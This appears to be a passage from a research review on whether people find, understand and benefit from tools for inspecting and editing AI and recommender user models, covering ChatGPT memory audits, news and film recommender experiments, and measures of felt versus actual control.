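The memories were mostly faithful to what people had written. Another language model compared each one with the user's full history and classified 77 per cent as repeating or summarising something the user had said, 14 per cent as reasonable inferences, and 9 per cent as having weak support or none. When someone asked for bands like Nirvana, for instance, the system stored a memory that they liked Nirvana. That is probably true, but it is inferred, just as Jane's taste was inferred from the musicals she bought.

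The saved notes covered a small part of what the conversations revealed. Dash and colleagues trained other language models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking and also applied them to messages that ChatGPT had not turned into memories. The share of notes with sensitive personal data rose from 28 per cent to between 32 and 35 per cent. They also built a tool that rewords a message before the user sends it. For example, it changes "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to a general question about strategies for quitting, which gets a similar answer without revealing that the user needs to quit.

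The audit did not test whether deleting a memory changes later answers, or whether anything outside the list still affects them. In April 2025, OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory to draw on past conversations as well as saved notes. A user who checks every note and deletes the one about fear of failure may still have the conversation that produced it in their history. Researchers could measure the effect of past conversations by giving two accounts the same saved notes but different histories, asking both the same questions and comparing the answers. They could then delete the conversations and ask again.

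## Do people find, understand and use the tools?

A tool for editing what a system does helps only the people who use it. They first have to find the right page, understand what it shows and decide that a change is worth the trouble. Studies often measure only one of these steps. Page visits show that people found a page, but not that they understood it. A researcher can check understanding in a test session, but participants look at the page because they were asked to, so only records of what people do on their own show whether they use the tool.

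### From Tutor to Tutor3

In a field trial of Tutor, Czarkowski and Kay's first teaching system of this kind, students could look at the adaptation or ignore it. *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization* reports that 113 students registered and 29 per cent of them (about 33) explored how Tutor adapted its material. Of those, 27 per cent checked what it had included and where it had left something out. That is about nine students, or 8 per cent of everyone who registered. The paper describes this as quite successful. The figures don't show whether the 80 students who didn't explore the adaptation missed the feature or saw it and weren't interested.

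Some students in the trial did not realise that they could change the adaptation at any time by changing their answers to the profile questions. When the researchers tested a second version, they found that users could not scrutinise its adaptation effectively, so they completely redesigned the explanation for Tutor3.

They then watched five people use Tutor3 while thinking aloud. Each participant played Fred, an invented student who wanted to learn Unix and had no interest in its history, so that all five would see the same pages. Their worksheet had three kinds of task. First, participants filled in Fred's profile and explained what Tutor3 would do with it. Next, they had to find out whether a particular page had changed because of Fred's answers, which meant noticing the link at the bottom. Finally, they predicted how a sentence would read if Fred wanted to revise instead of learn, then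 changed his profile to check their prediction.

| Participant | Finding the explanation | Understanding the highlighted text | Changing the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, adult | Needed help | Partly | Could not find the profile |
| 2, adult | Needed help | Yes | Yes |
| 3, computer science student | Missed it at first | Only later in the session | Yes |
| 4, computer science student | Found it alone | Yes | Yes |
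| 5, school pupil | A browser fault opened it | Yes | Yes |

Only one of the five found the link unaided. The paper is inconsistent about participant 3, whom it describes in one place as discovering the highlighting and in another as needing help to find the link. Before seeing the highlighting, this student had tried changing the profile, returning to the page and looking for differences, which revealed what Tutor3 had added but not what it had left out. Participant 4 understood the highlighting but did not realise that it also showed how the page would read with a different answer.

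Users' expectations were also a problem. After filling in the profile, participant 4 believed that Fred would have no influence over the adaptation, participant 3 thought Fred might but did not know how, and participant 5 did not realise that he could change his answers later, despite a message to that effect at the top of the same screen. Czarkowski and Kay concluded that users expect a system to adapt to them but do not expect to be able to control it. If that is right, a clearer link solves only part of the problem, because people rarely look for a control they don't believe exists. The researchers suggested a short tutorial but admitted that it would help only the students who did it.

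Five people are enough to expose a badly placed link, but not to estimate how many users would miss it. The participants also followed a worksheet with instructions to investigate, and they had no personal stake in Fred's profile. The study is therefore better evidence of what people can do with Tutor3 than of what they would do in ordinary use.

Its successor, SASY, put the explanation in a panel beside the page, which removed the step where most of the five got stuck. Czarkowski evaluated SASY's tools and wrote guidelines for other designers.

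*Evaluating Three Scrutability and Three Privacy User Privileges* describes a larger evaluation of SUMI, a prototype service that would let people share their user models from social networks and shops with educational systems. The researchers asked separately whether 107 users found the proposed controls acceptable, could achieve what they wanted with them, and understood the consequences. Users generally approved of the controls, but their approval doesn't show that they would use them.

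### Lists of inferred interests

Advertising pages give a better idea of awareness, because they belong to services that people already use for other reasons. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey of 963 American Facebook users, 74 per cent had not known that Facebook kept a list of their traits and interests for advertisers. After the researchers directed the users to the list, 59 per cent said it described them accurately and 27 per cent said it did not. About half were uncomfortable that Facebook had made it.

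The survey describes Facebook in 2018, when the list was in the site's advertising settings. Platforms have since moved such lists closer to the content they affect. For example, people can open Instagram's "Your Algorithm", introduced in late 2025, from the app's short-video section to see and adjust the topics it has inferred.

Users seem to find the newer lists accurate, since they accepted about 88.5 per cent of the interests in Meta's review. This figure is not directly comparable with Pew's, because Pew counted people and Meta counted entries. At Meta's rate, someone with 20 interests would have two or three wrong ones on average, and might still reasonably call the list accurate.

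Neither figure measures how often people use the tools. Pew instructed its survey respondents to open the list, and Meta's reviewers rated their interests for a study. Meta's experiments on whether edits work also began with people who had already added an interest, so they don't measure how many users make edits.

### What people know about an assistant's memory

An AI assistant's memory is harder to notice than a list of advertising interests, because the assistant can add to it during an ordinary conversation. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that only 4.6 per cent of 7,051 ChatGPT memory updates followed a direct command from the user, close to the 4 per cent that Dash and colleagues found in their audit. People can control the rest only if they know that ChatGPT saves information and go back to check what it has saved.

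Many users do not know how a chatbot's memory works. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, mostly students, about ChatGPT's memory. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means looking up stored information and adding it to the language model's input.) Some thought that the memory lasted only for one conversation. Others thought that their chats were added to the model's training data and became part of its general knowledge. A third group thought, more accurately, that the system selects or summarises certain points and stores them separately. Several said that they had no idea how it worked, and one AI researcher had never used the feature.

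These beliefs affect whether people look for the controls. Someone who thinks closing the window erases everything has no reason to search for a page of saved memories, and may reveal more as a result. People may also see no point in deleting a note if they think the information is already part of the model. Even those who understand how the memory works do not always use the controls. One participant had turned the memory on but never opened the page for managing it.

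Instead, these users mostly worked outside the official tools. They left out personal details, removed names before pasting in text, or started a new conversation. One user started over after ChatGPT kept rewriting code to meet a requirement that no longer applied. A count of edits and deletions would not include these actions, although each is an attempt to control what information the system has.

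People can be unpleasantly surprised when they see what a system remembers about them. Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026), in *AI Never Forgets*, interviewed 20 ChatGPT users from varied backgrounds. Most reacted negatively because what ChatGPT remembered about them violated their expectations. They described its memory as more detailed than a person's and less prone to forgetting. They also saw benefits, including that being remembered helped them build a relationship with the chatbot. They asked for more visibility and control.

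Some people doubt that the controls work as they appear to. One of the Chinese participants could delete a memory on the screen but doubted that it would disappear from the company's database. In *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), an interview study of people with AI companions, one participant was sure that the provider kept a copy. Others felt more in control, especially of how the companion saw them. These reactions are compatible, because deleting a memory may well change how a companion talks to someone without removing the company's record.

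These studies are all small, and the Chinese participants were younger and better educated than the general population, so the findings show which misunderstandings exist but not how common they are. The products also change quickly. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* describes a 2026 system called Dreaming, which continuously combines information from a user's conversations and updates it. For example, a note about going to Singapore in July changes to the past tense after the trip. This makes outdated notes less of a problem, but according to the article's headline, OpenAI admits that users can't see all of the profile. A user who understands everything on the page could therefore still have an incomplete picture.

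### The controls people ask for

Participants in the Chinese study wanted to decide in advance what the assistant stored. One suggested a warning icon that would show a proposed update and ask whether to accept it. Zhang and colleagues turned this into a design in which each new memory stays "pending" until the user approves, edits or rejects it. This would solve much of the awareness problem, because users would regularly see requests for approval. It would also bring back the interruptions that Jameson warned about, since an assistant that saved ten notes a week would ask for approval more than 500 times a year.

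Expiry dates would demand less attention. One participant wanted timed deletion, and another wanted to separate recent memories from long-term ones. *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) reports similar requests from users of AI companions. One companion still treated a user as having a cold weeks later. Another user preferred that the companion not store passing moods at all, but said that if it had to, "one week is enough". Choosing the period is difficult, since a week suits a bad mood but is too short for an allergy.

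People also wanted to know when a memory affected an answer. A participant in the Chinese study complained that ChatGPT showed what it had saved but never which memories it used, and wondered whether it used all of them every time. A note beside an answer could link to the memory that affected it, much as Tutor3's link opened a list of the profile answers that had affected the page. People would see the note when they noticed a mistake, so they would not have to remember to check their settings.

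One companion user preferred to be asked before each use of a memory, and found it less acceptable for the companion to bring up memories without asking. Others focused on being able to inspect, correct or delete what it held. *Before Bringing It Up* points out that a permission question can itself be an unwanted reminder. For example, if Jane has just got over a break-up, an assistant that asks whether it may mention the break-up has already reminded her of it.

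Some users want systems to remember more. *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025) studied people who built their own supportive chatbots. Several wanted to remove certain conversations, but one wanted to preserve everything, and another designed sticky notes for marking meaningful conversations to revisit later. Counting deletions would wrongly suggest that this last person had no use for the controls.

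### Two readings of low use

If only 8 per cent of users inspect a model, the tools may have failed, perhaps because they are hard to find or understand, or because people do not know they exist. Alternatively, the tools may be like a fire extinguisher, which is worth having even though most people never use it. Kay expected learners to leave the controls alone for long periods, which fits the second explanation.

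*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports the best evidence for the second reading. In its trial, 19 people used an emotional-support companion called PAIR for 14 days. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how well it had understood them, and the procedure called for a correction if the rating was 4 or lower. They wrote 44 corrections in 1,093 sessions, or 4 per cent. Seven said only that the participant could not judge. Of the rest, 15 concerned the person's emotions, eight the situation, eight the companion's memory and six the kind of help it offered. Since 96 per cent of the ratings were 5 or higher, participants wrote a correction most of the times the procedure called for one. The request was part of the session, so they did not have to find the tool themselves.

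In interviews afterwards, however, 12 of the 19 participants said the companion had forgotten earlier context, and eight said it had misjudged how strongly they felt. Some of those errors probably happened in sessions they rated 5 or above, so the number of corrections probably understates the number of mistakes. Nine participants also described corrections that did not last, or said they had eventually stopped making them. One had to repeat a correction two or three times before noticing an improvement. People can therefore find, understand and use a tool, then sensibly give up on it. They would look the same in the usage figures as people who never had a complaint.

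The fire-extinguisher comparison also holds only if people know where the extinguisher is and can tell when there is a fire. Most of Pew's respondents did not know the list existed, and most of the Tutor3 participants did not find the explanation by themselves, even with a worksheet instructing them to look for it. A wrong inference may also go unnoticed if its only effect is that Mynews leaves out a story Jane would have liked. Low use is therefore more worrying where errors are hard to notice than in a conversation, where a companion's mistake is often obvious.

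Researchers could tell the two readings apart by measuring use among people whose user models contain an error that matters to them. For example, two services might each have 1,000 users, of whom 80 open their profile in a year.

| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who open their profile | 80 | 80 |
| Users with an error that matters to them | 80 | 400 |
| Of those, users who open their profile | 72 | 32 |
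| Share of affected users who open it | 90% | 8% |

Both services would report that 8 per cent of users opened their profile page. In service A, nearly everyone who needs the page finds it. In service B, people whose profiles contain an error are no more likely to open the page than anyone else, which suggests that they do not know about the error or the page.

To get these figures, researchers would have to review a random sample of profiles with the people they describe, including people who had never opened their profiles, and ask which errors they would want to correct. The 179 incidents that Xu and colleagues collected cannot provide these figures because the study recruited only people who had already wanted an AI assistant to forget something. The service's records could then show whether affected users never opened the page, read it without correcting anything, or made a correction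 that did not last.

To test why users leave errors in their profiles uncorrected, a service could randomly give some users a link to the correction page beside each recommendation and leave the others with the page in the settings. If users with errors corrected them much more often in the first group, the settings page had been too hard to find. The service could also ask users who opened the link and recognised an error, but didn't correct it, whether they thought a correction would work. Those who said yes would be the strongest evidence that the error was too small to be worth their time.

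## Does user correction make a model more accurate?

When researchers in Pittsburgh tested whether user corrections improve a model, news readers who could edit their profiles got worse recommendations than those who could not. Advocates of scrutable models assume that corrections help, because people know things about themselves that a program does not.

### The YourNews experiment

*Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems* (Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues, 2007) describes YourNews, which collected stories from 62 news feeds and learned each reader's interests from the stories they opened. Its profile for each news category was a list of words, with the more important ones in larger type. A reader could remove a word with one click, restore it or type a new one, and the recommendations changed immediately. Pointing at a headline showed the story's key words, so readers could guess which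 stories an edit would affect.

Ten graduate students acted as information analysts. Each prepared one report on school security after a series of shootings and another on contaminated food. They used the editable version for one topic, and for the other a version that learned in the same way but hid the profile. They worked on each topic in two 15-minute sessions, and the second session added nine days of news.

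The researchers judged the reports on precision (the share of selected items that were relevant) and recall (the share of the topic's main events that the report covered). Each topic had about nine main events.

| Measure | With editing | Without editing |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, both topics | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Recall, contaminated food | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Recall, school security | 0.71 | 0.78 |

The paper gives no significance test for the reports, but the recommendations in the second session were significantly less precise in the editable version. Participants seemed to notice the lower precision. The share of stories they closed within five seconds rose from 12 per cent in the first session to 33 per cent in the second with editing, but fell from 26 to 23 per cent without it.

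Ahn and colleagues then compared how much each person had edited with the precision of the top 20 recommendations.

| Topic | Participant | Words added | Words removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.61 |
| Food | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Food | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.52 |
| Food | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Food | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Schools | 5 | 1 | 15 | 0.30 |
| Schools | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.90 |
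| Schools | 9 | 3 | 4 | 0.84 |
| Schools | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Schools | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

On both topics, people who edited more tended to get worse recommendations. The number of edits accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in precision on the school topic, but only 16 per cent on the food topic. When the researchers counted each removal as four edits, these figures rose to 98 and 42 per cent, and weights above four fitted less well. They took this as some evidence that removing a word did about four times as much harm as adding one.

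### How deleting a word can backfire

An invented example shows why removals might be worse. Suppose Jane is following an outbreak of food poisoning from spinach, and her profile has two words, "spinach" with weight 0.8 and "coli" with weight 0.6. YourNews split text at spaces and punctuation, so the bacterium E. coli could appear in a profile as just "coli". Jane thinks "coli" is a stray fragment and deletes it.

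YourNews scored stories by cosine similarity, which compares the proportions of the words in a profile and a story. If p is the list of weights in the profile and d the list for the story, the score is

(p · d) / (|p| × |d|),

where p · d multiplies the matching weights and adds the results, and |p| and |d| are the lengths of the two lists when treated as arrows. All the lengths here are 1 before the deletion. The outbreak story therefore scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96.

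| Story | Weight of "spinach" | Weight of "coli" | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.6 |
| Spinach recipe | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Deleting "coli" makes the recipe a perfect match and leaves the outbreak story well behind, because that was the only word that distinguished the two stories.

Adding a word is often safer. If Jane keeps both words and adds "lettuce" with a weight of 0.5, and neither story mentions lettuce, the stories' scores fall to about 0.86 and 0.72, but their order stays the same. An added word does harm mainly when it appears in stories she doesn't want.

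### Did the edits cause the poor results?

The close fit on the school topic depends heavily on Participant 5, who removed 15 words and had by far the worst precision. Without that participant, the number of edits still accounts for 87 per cent of the variation in precision among the other four. But the fall in precision per edit halves, from about 0.04 to 0.02, and counting removals as four edits no longer improves the fit. Two of those four edited nothing, so this is very thin evidence for a general rule.

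People may also edit more because their recommendations are poor. Participant 5's precision was already below 0.4 when the second session began, which could have resulted from earlier edits or prompted more of them. Participants 3 and 5 both got good recommendations on their other topic, where they couldn't edit. This makes it less likely that they were bad at using a news system, but the other topic was also a different task.

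The researchers' measure of success may have made some sensible edits look harmful. By the second session, participants wanted new information, and many complained that YourNews kept putting stories they already knew at the top. Ahn and colleagues suggest that some people removed words to push those stories down. Those stories still counted as relevant, so getting rid of them lowered precision. But this doesn't explain why the reports written with the editable version also covered fewer events.

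Researchers could replay the logs to separate cause from effect. They would take a participant's profile at a given moment, restore the deleted words, and score the same stories with both versions. If the restored profile did better, the deletions had caused harm, regardless of why the participant made them.

### Good profiles and bad profiles

In an earlier experiment, published in 2004, Annika Waern found that editing could improve incomplete or bad news profiles but typically harmed good ones. Readers saw the effect of a change only when the next batch of news arrived. Ahn and colleagues expected immediate results to help people learn from their mistakes, but this didn't happen. They concluded that participants probably could not tell good recommendations from bad ones, much as Waern's readers could not tell good profiles from bad.

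Rudström and Waern, in *Can readers understand their profiles?*, also found that people's ratings of their profiles did not correlate with how well the profiles filtered the news, and that editing profiles the software had learned did not improve the filtering. Writing a profile at the start did improve it, and the benefit remained after the software had learned from their feedback. The software has no other information about a new user, so almost anything true that the person tells it is useful.

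Another Pittsburgh system, *NewsMe* (Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky, 2007), let people edit a list of articles instead of words. Twenty graduate students researched the Iraq war and the American car market, using a different version of the program for each topic. In one version, they chose which stories to put on a "Tracked News" list or a "Blacklist", and could later move or remove them. The other version automatically tracked every story they read. Neither version produced significantly better recommendations than the other.

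Hardly anyone changed past choices. At each stage, one student on each topic made several changes, and that student's top 60 recommendations had the lowest precision for the topic.

| Topic and stage | Changes by the heaviest editor | Their precision | Precision for students who changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, second stage | 5 | 10% | 31–52% |
| Iraq, third stage | 3 | 4% | 5–46% |
| Cars, second stage | 8 | 5% | 6–16% |
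| Cars, third stage | 5 | 5.5% | 6–14% |

Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky concluded that making many changes could make performance much worse. But the student with the highest precision on Iraq at the second stage, 52 per cent, fell to 6 per cent at the third without changing anything. Precision could evidently fall sharply for other reasons, and two heavy editors are too few to show that editing caused their decline.

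A larger experiment with films supports Waern's distinction. In *Hypothetical Recommendation*, Schaffer, Höllerer and O'Donovan (2015) asked people to import their film ratings from services such as Netflix, rate some recommendations, update their profiles and then rate a new set. They analysed the 129 people who made enough changes. The paper labels its two groups inconsistently, but its stated conclusion is that editing helped people whose first recommendations were poor and did little for the rest. Error fell by 6.7 per cent for those with poor first recommendations and rose by 1.1 per cent for the others. Chance could produce some of this pattern, because people who get an unusually bad first list will tend to get a better second one even if they edit nothing.

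In this experiment, each deletion was associated with a fall of more than 4 per cent in the error among people who had poor first recommendations and saw new ones after every change. Without the live updates, deletions did not help. The interface could draw lines from a film in the profile, through viewers with similar tastes, to the resulting recommendations, so people could find and remove the rating behind a bad suggestion. YourNews readers also saw immediate results, but they had to work out which of many words was causing the problem. The deletion figures come from only 21 people.

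People did not judge the effects well even when they could see them. In the group with live updates, people's ratings of the recommendations' accuracy rose by 16 per cent, just short of statistical significance, but measured accuracy stayed the same on average.

### Changing the words of a search

People had done better with a related task. When someone marks a search result as relevant, a search engine can add words from it to the query. Ahn and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Jürgen Koenemann and Nicholas Belkin in which searchers performed 15 per cent better when they could see and change these extra words, and needed fewer attempts to reach an equally good query.

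A searcher edits a few words to meet a current need and can judge the results immediately, whereas a news profile has to work for stories that nobody has written yet. Even in search, people can go wrong. Ryen White and Gary Marchionini found that suggesting extra words as people typed helped most early in an exploratory search, but could also send them in the wrong direction.

In a 2015 paper with Shuguang Han, Ahn and Brusilovsky reconsidered the value of open user models in personalised search. Di Sciascio and Brusilovsky later found that a search system with several kinds of control outperformed a simpler one when people actively used all the controls. Unlike the simpler system, it also drew on information from other users, so the controls may not explain all of the difference.

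### Real edits to concepts

Newer systems often replace single words with concepts such as "passage retrieval", which are easier to recognise and carry more meaning. In a 2023 laboratory study, 20 computer science researchers used a recommender that had inferred such concepts from 20 to 25 papers related to their interests. They first corrected the list, deleting about five concepts each and adding about one, and then chose concepts to emphasise or exclude. The first five recommendations improved from 51 to 75 out of 100 on a standard measure of whether the papers the researchers wanted were near the top.

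This is much better than the result for YourNews, but the researchers had deliberately made the starting profiles imperfect by adding papers from reference lists at random, so that participants would have something to fix. The study therefore fits the finding that editing helps bad profiles. Participants did nearly as well with a second system that only let them exclude whole papers. Its score rose from 48 to 68, a gain not significantly different from the first system's. Editing concepts may have mattered less than removing bad sources.

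*Bridging Personalization and Control in Scientific Personalized Search* (2024) applied a similar method to search. Two of its authors stood in for the original users and adjusted profiles for 30 queries. Before the changes, the first 20 results contained 75 per cent of the relevant papers they had identified. This rose to 82 per cent when they could select or exclude papers, and to 81 per cent when they could also edit concepts, although the second gain was significant only by a looser standard. The order of the results did not improve significantly. The authors had chosen queries that the software predicted would benefit from personalisation, and they knew what their edits were meant to achieve.

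The software's ability to identify such queries may be more useful than the small gains. It predicted fairly well when an ordinary search would do badly, so it could prompt users for corrections only in those cases. In Jane's case, Mynews would prompt her to check her profile only when its results were poor.

### Simulated edits to text

Most tests of natural-language profiles have used no human editors. In *TEARS* (Penaloza, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a language model rewrote summaries of people's tastes. In one test, it swapped each person's favourite and least favourite genres. In another, it replaced a sentence to favour a film that the system had ranked between 100th and 500th, without naming the film. The recommendations changed as intended, and the chosen film typically rose by tens of places.

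These tests measure whether the system follows an edit, not whether the edit is correct. If the language model rewrites a comedy lover's profile to say that they now hate comedies, a system that drops every comedy gets a perfect score, even though the profile has become less accurate. The same paper measured accuracy separately, using only the original summaries, so its results do not show whether editing makes a profile more accurate.

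Its system, TEARS, combines the summary with a hidden embedding of the person's history:

z = αs + (1 − α)h,

where s represents the text, h the history and α how much the text counts. At α = 1, the system uses only the text and follows edits most closely. Accuracy generally peaked somewhere between 0 and 1, so the most accurate setting was not the most obedient one.

Even following a correction is difficult for a model when people say what they don't want. In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) added a sentence to text profiles asking for more or less of a genre, or of subjects that upset some viewers, such as the death of a dog. For each request, they ranked 50 films that matched the subject and 50 that did not, and calculated how often a matching film ranked above a non-matching one. A random order would give 50 per cent.

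| Ranking method | Change after asking for more | Change after asking for less |
|---|---|---|
| A language model scores each film | +4.8 points | −2.7 points |
| The system compares embeddings of the profile and the film | +6.4 points | +4.7 points |

With embeddings, asking for less of something produced more of it. Comparing embeddings probably detects that a profile mentions dogs dying but misses the "does not want". Penaloza and colleagues had a similar problem with short instructions such as "Less action movies", and solved it by subtracting the instruction from the person's history instead of adding it. A user who didn't know this could write a truthful correction and get worse recommendations as a result.

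An edit can also damage parts of the profile that nobody meant to change. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) tested this on profiles of fashion shoppers by adding or removing a colour or type of clothing. Two AI judges found that at least 98 per cent of the edits left the other preferences intact. This supports the editing method, but it doesn't show that shoppers would make the right edits.

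*Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026) came close to testing real corrections to an AI-inferred profile. People rated themselves on a series of statements, then reviewed the AI's ratings alongside excerpts from their own conversations. The next stage tested whether the profile led to suitable responses in workplace situations, but it used the unreviewed version. The paper says that a corrected profile would have been preferable, and presents the work as a first test of feasibility. Meta's experiments with Instagram did use real edits, but they again measured whether the system followed the edits by showing matching videos, not whether the edits made it more accurate.

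### Accurate about what?

Researchers usually call a recommender accurate if it predicts what people do next. Zhou and colleagues list several reasons for editing a profile that conflict with this definition, such as wanting to form new habits or choosing a film to watch with children. They still measured accuracy against the next film in each person's viewing history, though they measured obedience separately.

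Suppose Jane watches eight musicals and two documentaries in ten evenings, then writes in her profile that she wants to watch more documentaries. If researchers check the edited profile against those same ten evenings, it looks wrong because it favours documentaries, which she rarely chose. But if the service applies her edit, she might watch five documentaries over the next ten evenings. The recommendations would have changed the behaviour that researchers use to score them, so old records cannot show whether her edit was good. A better test would apply the edits of some users, chosen at random, and later ask everyone whether they were happy with what they had watched.

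Asking people whether a profile describes them well is not a substitute for testing its recommendations. *SciNUP* (2025) cites a study of music recommendation in which this judgement correlated only weakly with the quality of the recommendations, and Rudström and Waern had found much the same with news. A profile might match how someone sees themselves and still poorly predict what they will enjoy on a particular evening.

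People may also edit a profile to look better than they are. None of these experiments gave participants much reason to do so, since a student gains nothing by exaggerating an interest in food poisoning. People have more reason to if a teacher or manager can see the profile. In a learner model, a short test can check a pupil's claim to know fractions, but no such test exists for Jane's claim to be interested in economic policy. She might make the same edit to describe an ambition or to impress someone. Researchers could estimate how often people edit to impress others by telling a random half of users that only the program will read their profiles, telling the rest that a colleague will too, and comparing the edits.

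A profile could avoid some of this confusion by having separate entries for what a person does and what they want. "Mostly watches musicals" and "wants to watch more documentaries" can both be true of Jane. A service could use the first to predict her next choice and the second to decide what to suggest, and she could change the second without making the record of what she watches inaccurate.

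## Does feeling in control mean being in control?

Jane might ask a film service for more documentaries and feel in control whether or not the service offers her any. Researchers measure control and agency in several ways, only some of which could show whether the service did what she asked.

| Measure | What researchers record | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Control questionnaire | Agreement with statements such as "I felt in control" | The person's experience |
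| Agency rating | How strongly someone believes their action caused an outcome | The person's experience |
| Intentional binding | How close together an action and its outcome seem in time | The person's experience, indirectly |
| Usage log | How often people open or move a control | The person's behaviour |
| Comparison with no action | How much the output changes because someone used the control | The system's behaviour |

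Writers on human-computer interaction use "agency" both for being in control and for feeling in control. Of the 161 papers that Bennett and colleagues reviewed, only 58 explicitly defined agency or autonomy. Eighty dealt only with its material side (roughly, what people can do or bring about), 46 only with how people experience it, and 33 with both. Two papers may therefore both report that a design increased agency, even if users could do more in one study and felt more like the cause of what happened in the other.

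### What a control questionnaire asks

In *Inspectability and Control in Social Recommenders*, Knijnenburg, O'Donovan and colleagues (2012) investigated why controls make people more satisfied. Their music recommender, TasteWeights, found Facebook friends who liked the same bands as the user and recommended other bands those friends liked. Of the 267 participants, some first adjusted how much each of their own favourite bands counted, some adjusted how much each friend counted, and the rest adjusted nothing. All of them then saw either a plain list of ten recommendations or a graph linking their bands, their friends and the recommendations.

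Both the controls and the graph made the system easier to understand. People who understood it better felt more in control, and those who did thought better of the recommendations and were more satisfied. But the researchers randomly assigned only the controls and the graph. They measured understanding, felt control and satisfaction in one questionnaire at the end, so the order in which these affected each other is partly an assumption. Someone who enjoyed the music might have rated everything else more generously.

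The model includes a small side effect of the controls. Adjusting friends raised understanding directly by 0.668 standard deviations, but people who had done so spent 0.389 minutes less looking at their recommendations. Each minute of looking was associated with a rise of 0.231, so the total effect was

0.668 − (0.389 × 0.231) = 0.578.

The same calculation for people who adjusted bands gives 0.386, which was not statistically significant.

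The graph is the clearer example of people feeling in control without having actual control. Participants could click on it to follow the links but could not use it to change anything, yet they still felt more in control. One reason was that people recognised more of the bands when they could see which friends liked them, and those who recognised more felt more in control.

The wording of the questionnaire helps to explain this. *Experimental Materials Used in the Study on Inspectability and Control* (Knijnenburg, Rao and Kobsa, 2012) lists the four statements that made up the control scale. All four are complaints or requests, such as "TasteWeights restricted me in my choice of music" and "I would like to have more control over the recommendations". The researchers dropped a fifth statement, "I decided which information was used for recommendations", on statistical grounds. Of the five,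 it comes closest to describing actual control over a user model, and only 35 per cent of participants agreed with it. A good score on the remaining scale means that someone did not feel restricted, which could be true of a person who never wanted to change anything.

Beginners may be especially likely to feel in control when they are not. Mendez, Lukarov and colleagues, in *User Groups and Different Levels of Control in Recommender Systems*, describe an earlier experiment by Knijnenburg's group that compared five ways of interacting with a recommender. One was a list of popular items that users could not adjust. Novices gave it higher ratings for control, while experts felt least in control with it.

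### Measuring agency with a clock

Psychologists also look for signs of agency that don't depend on self-reports. The most widely used is intentional binding, in which someone presses a key, a tone follows, and the two events tend to seem closer together in time than they were.

One way to measure this uses a clock with a rotating hand. In the version that *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes, the hand goes round every 2,560 milliseconds. Participants press a key, hear a tone, or do both, and report where the hand was at the time. Trials with only a key press or only a tone show each person's usual errors. If the press seems later than usual and the tone earlier when the two occur together, the difference is the binding.

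A quicker method is to have people estimate the interval. Suppose a tone always comes 400 milliseconds after another event. Jane judges the gap to be 430 milliseconds when the computer produces both events, and 370 when she presses a key to produce the tone. Her binding is 430 − 370 = 60 milliseconds.

In *Replicating and Applying a Neuro-Cognitive Experimental Technique in HCI Research*, Coyle (2013) explains why the technique appeals to designers, who had long said that users should feel in control but had no implicit way to measure that feeling. Coyle and colleagues found that a high level of computer assistance reduced people's sense of agency even when it helped them achieve their goals.

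Editing a profile is less direct than pressing a key to hear a tone, because it gives software an instruction to carry out later. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) studied instructions in two experiments. In the first, participants gave a general instruction by pressing the space bar or a specific one by pressing an arrow key. The computer responded with a spoken command, and an outcome followed. In the second, the researchers used a game to make the outcome matter more, and also asked participants directly whether they had caused it.

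Participants showed binding for the computer's first response but not for the final outcome. But when asked, they judged that they had caused the outcome if it was meaningful and their instruction was specific. If profiles work the same way, Jane might feel that she caused a confirmation message to appear but not next week's documentaries, unless something prompted her to make the connection.

Binding may not reveal much about agency. In *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, Dewey and Knoblich (2014) had 78 people press a key, hear a tone, and then hold down the space bar for as long as the gap between the two had seemed. After each block of trials, they asked, "How confident do you feel that your key presses produced the tones?" Participants showed clear binding on average, but those with more of it did not give significantly higher ratings.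 Binding also did not correlate with another supposed sign of agency, the tendency for tones people produce themselves to seem quieter.

Other work questions whether the effect depends on intention at all. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* cites studies that found similar binding without any intended action, and *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* describes research attributing binding to the perception that one event caused another. Bennett and colleagues note that the connection between binding and users' experience is unclear. Binding may still help to compare two kinds of button, but it is a poor basis for saying that people feel in control of a recommender, let alone that they are in control of it.

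### A slider that shuffled the feed

Fake controls separate the feeling of control from actual control more directly. In *The illusion of control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) gave people a Twitter feed with a slider labelled "popularity". In one version, the slider chose posts by popularity, and in another it shuffled them. People were more satisfied with the feed when they had a slider, whether or not it worked. The fake one raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale.

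Users also often took responsibility when the feed did not do what they expected, even when the slider was fake. This could matter more than the extra satisfaction, because people who blame themselves have no reason to report a broken control. The controls on participants' own social media accounts made little difference to their satisfaction, and many participants relied on their own methods, such as scrolling quickly past posts they didn't want.

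According to Mendez and colleagues, an experiment by Hijikata and colleagues had a different result. People were more satisfied with a recommender when its controls worked, but fake controls did not increase satisfaction.

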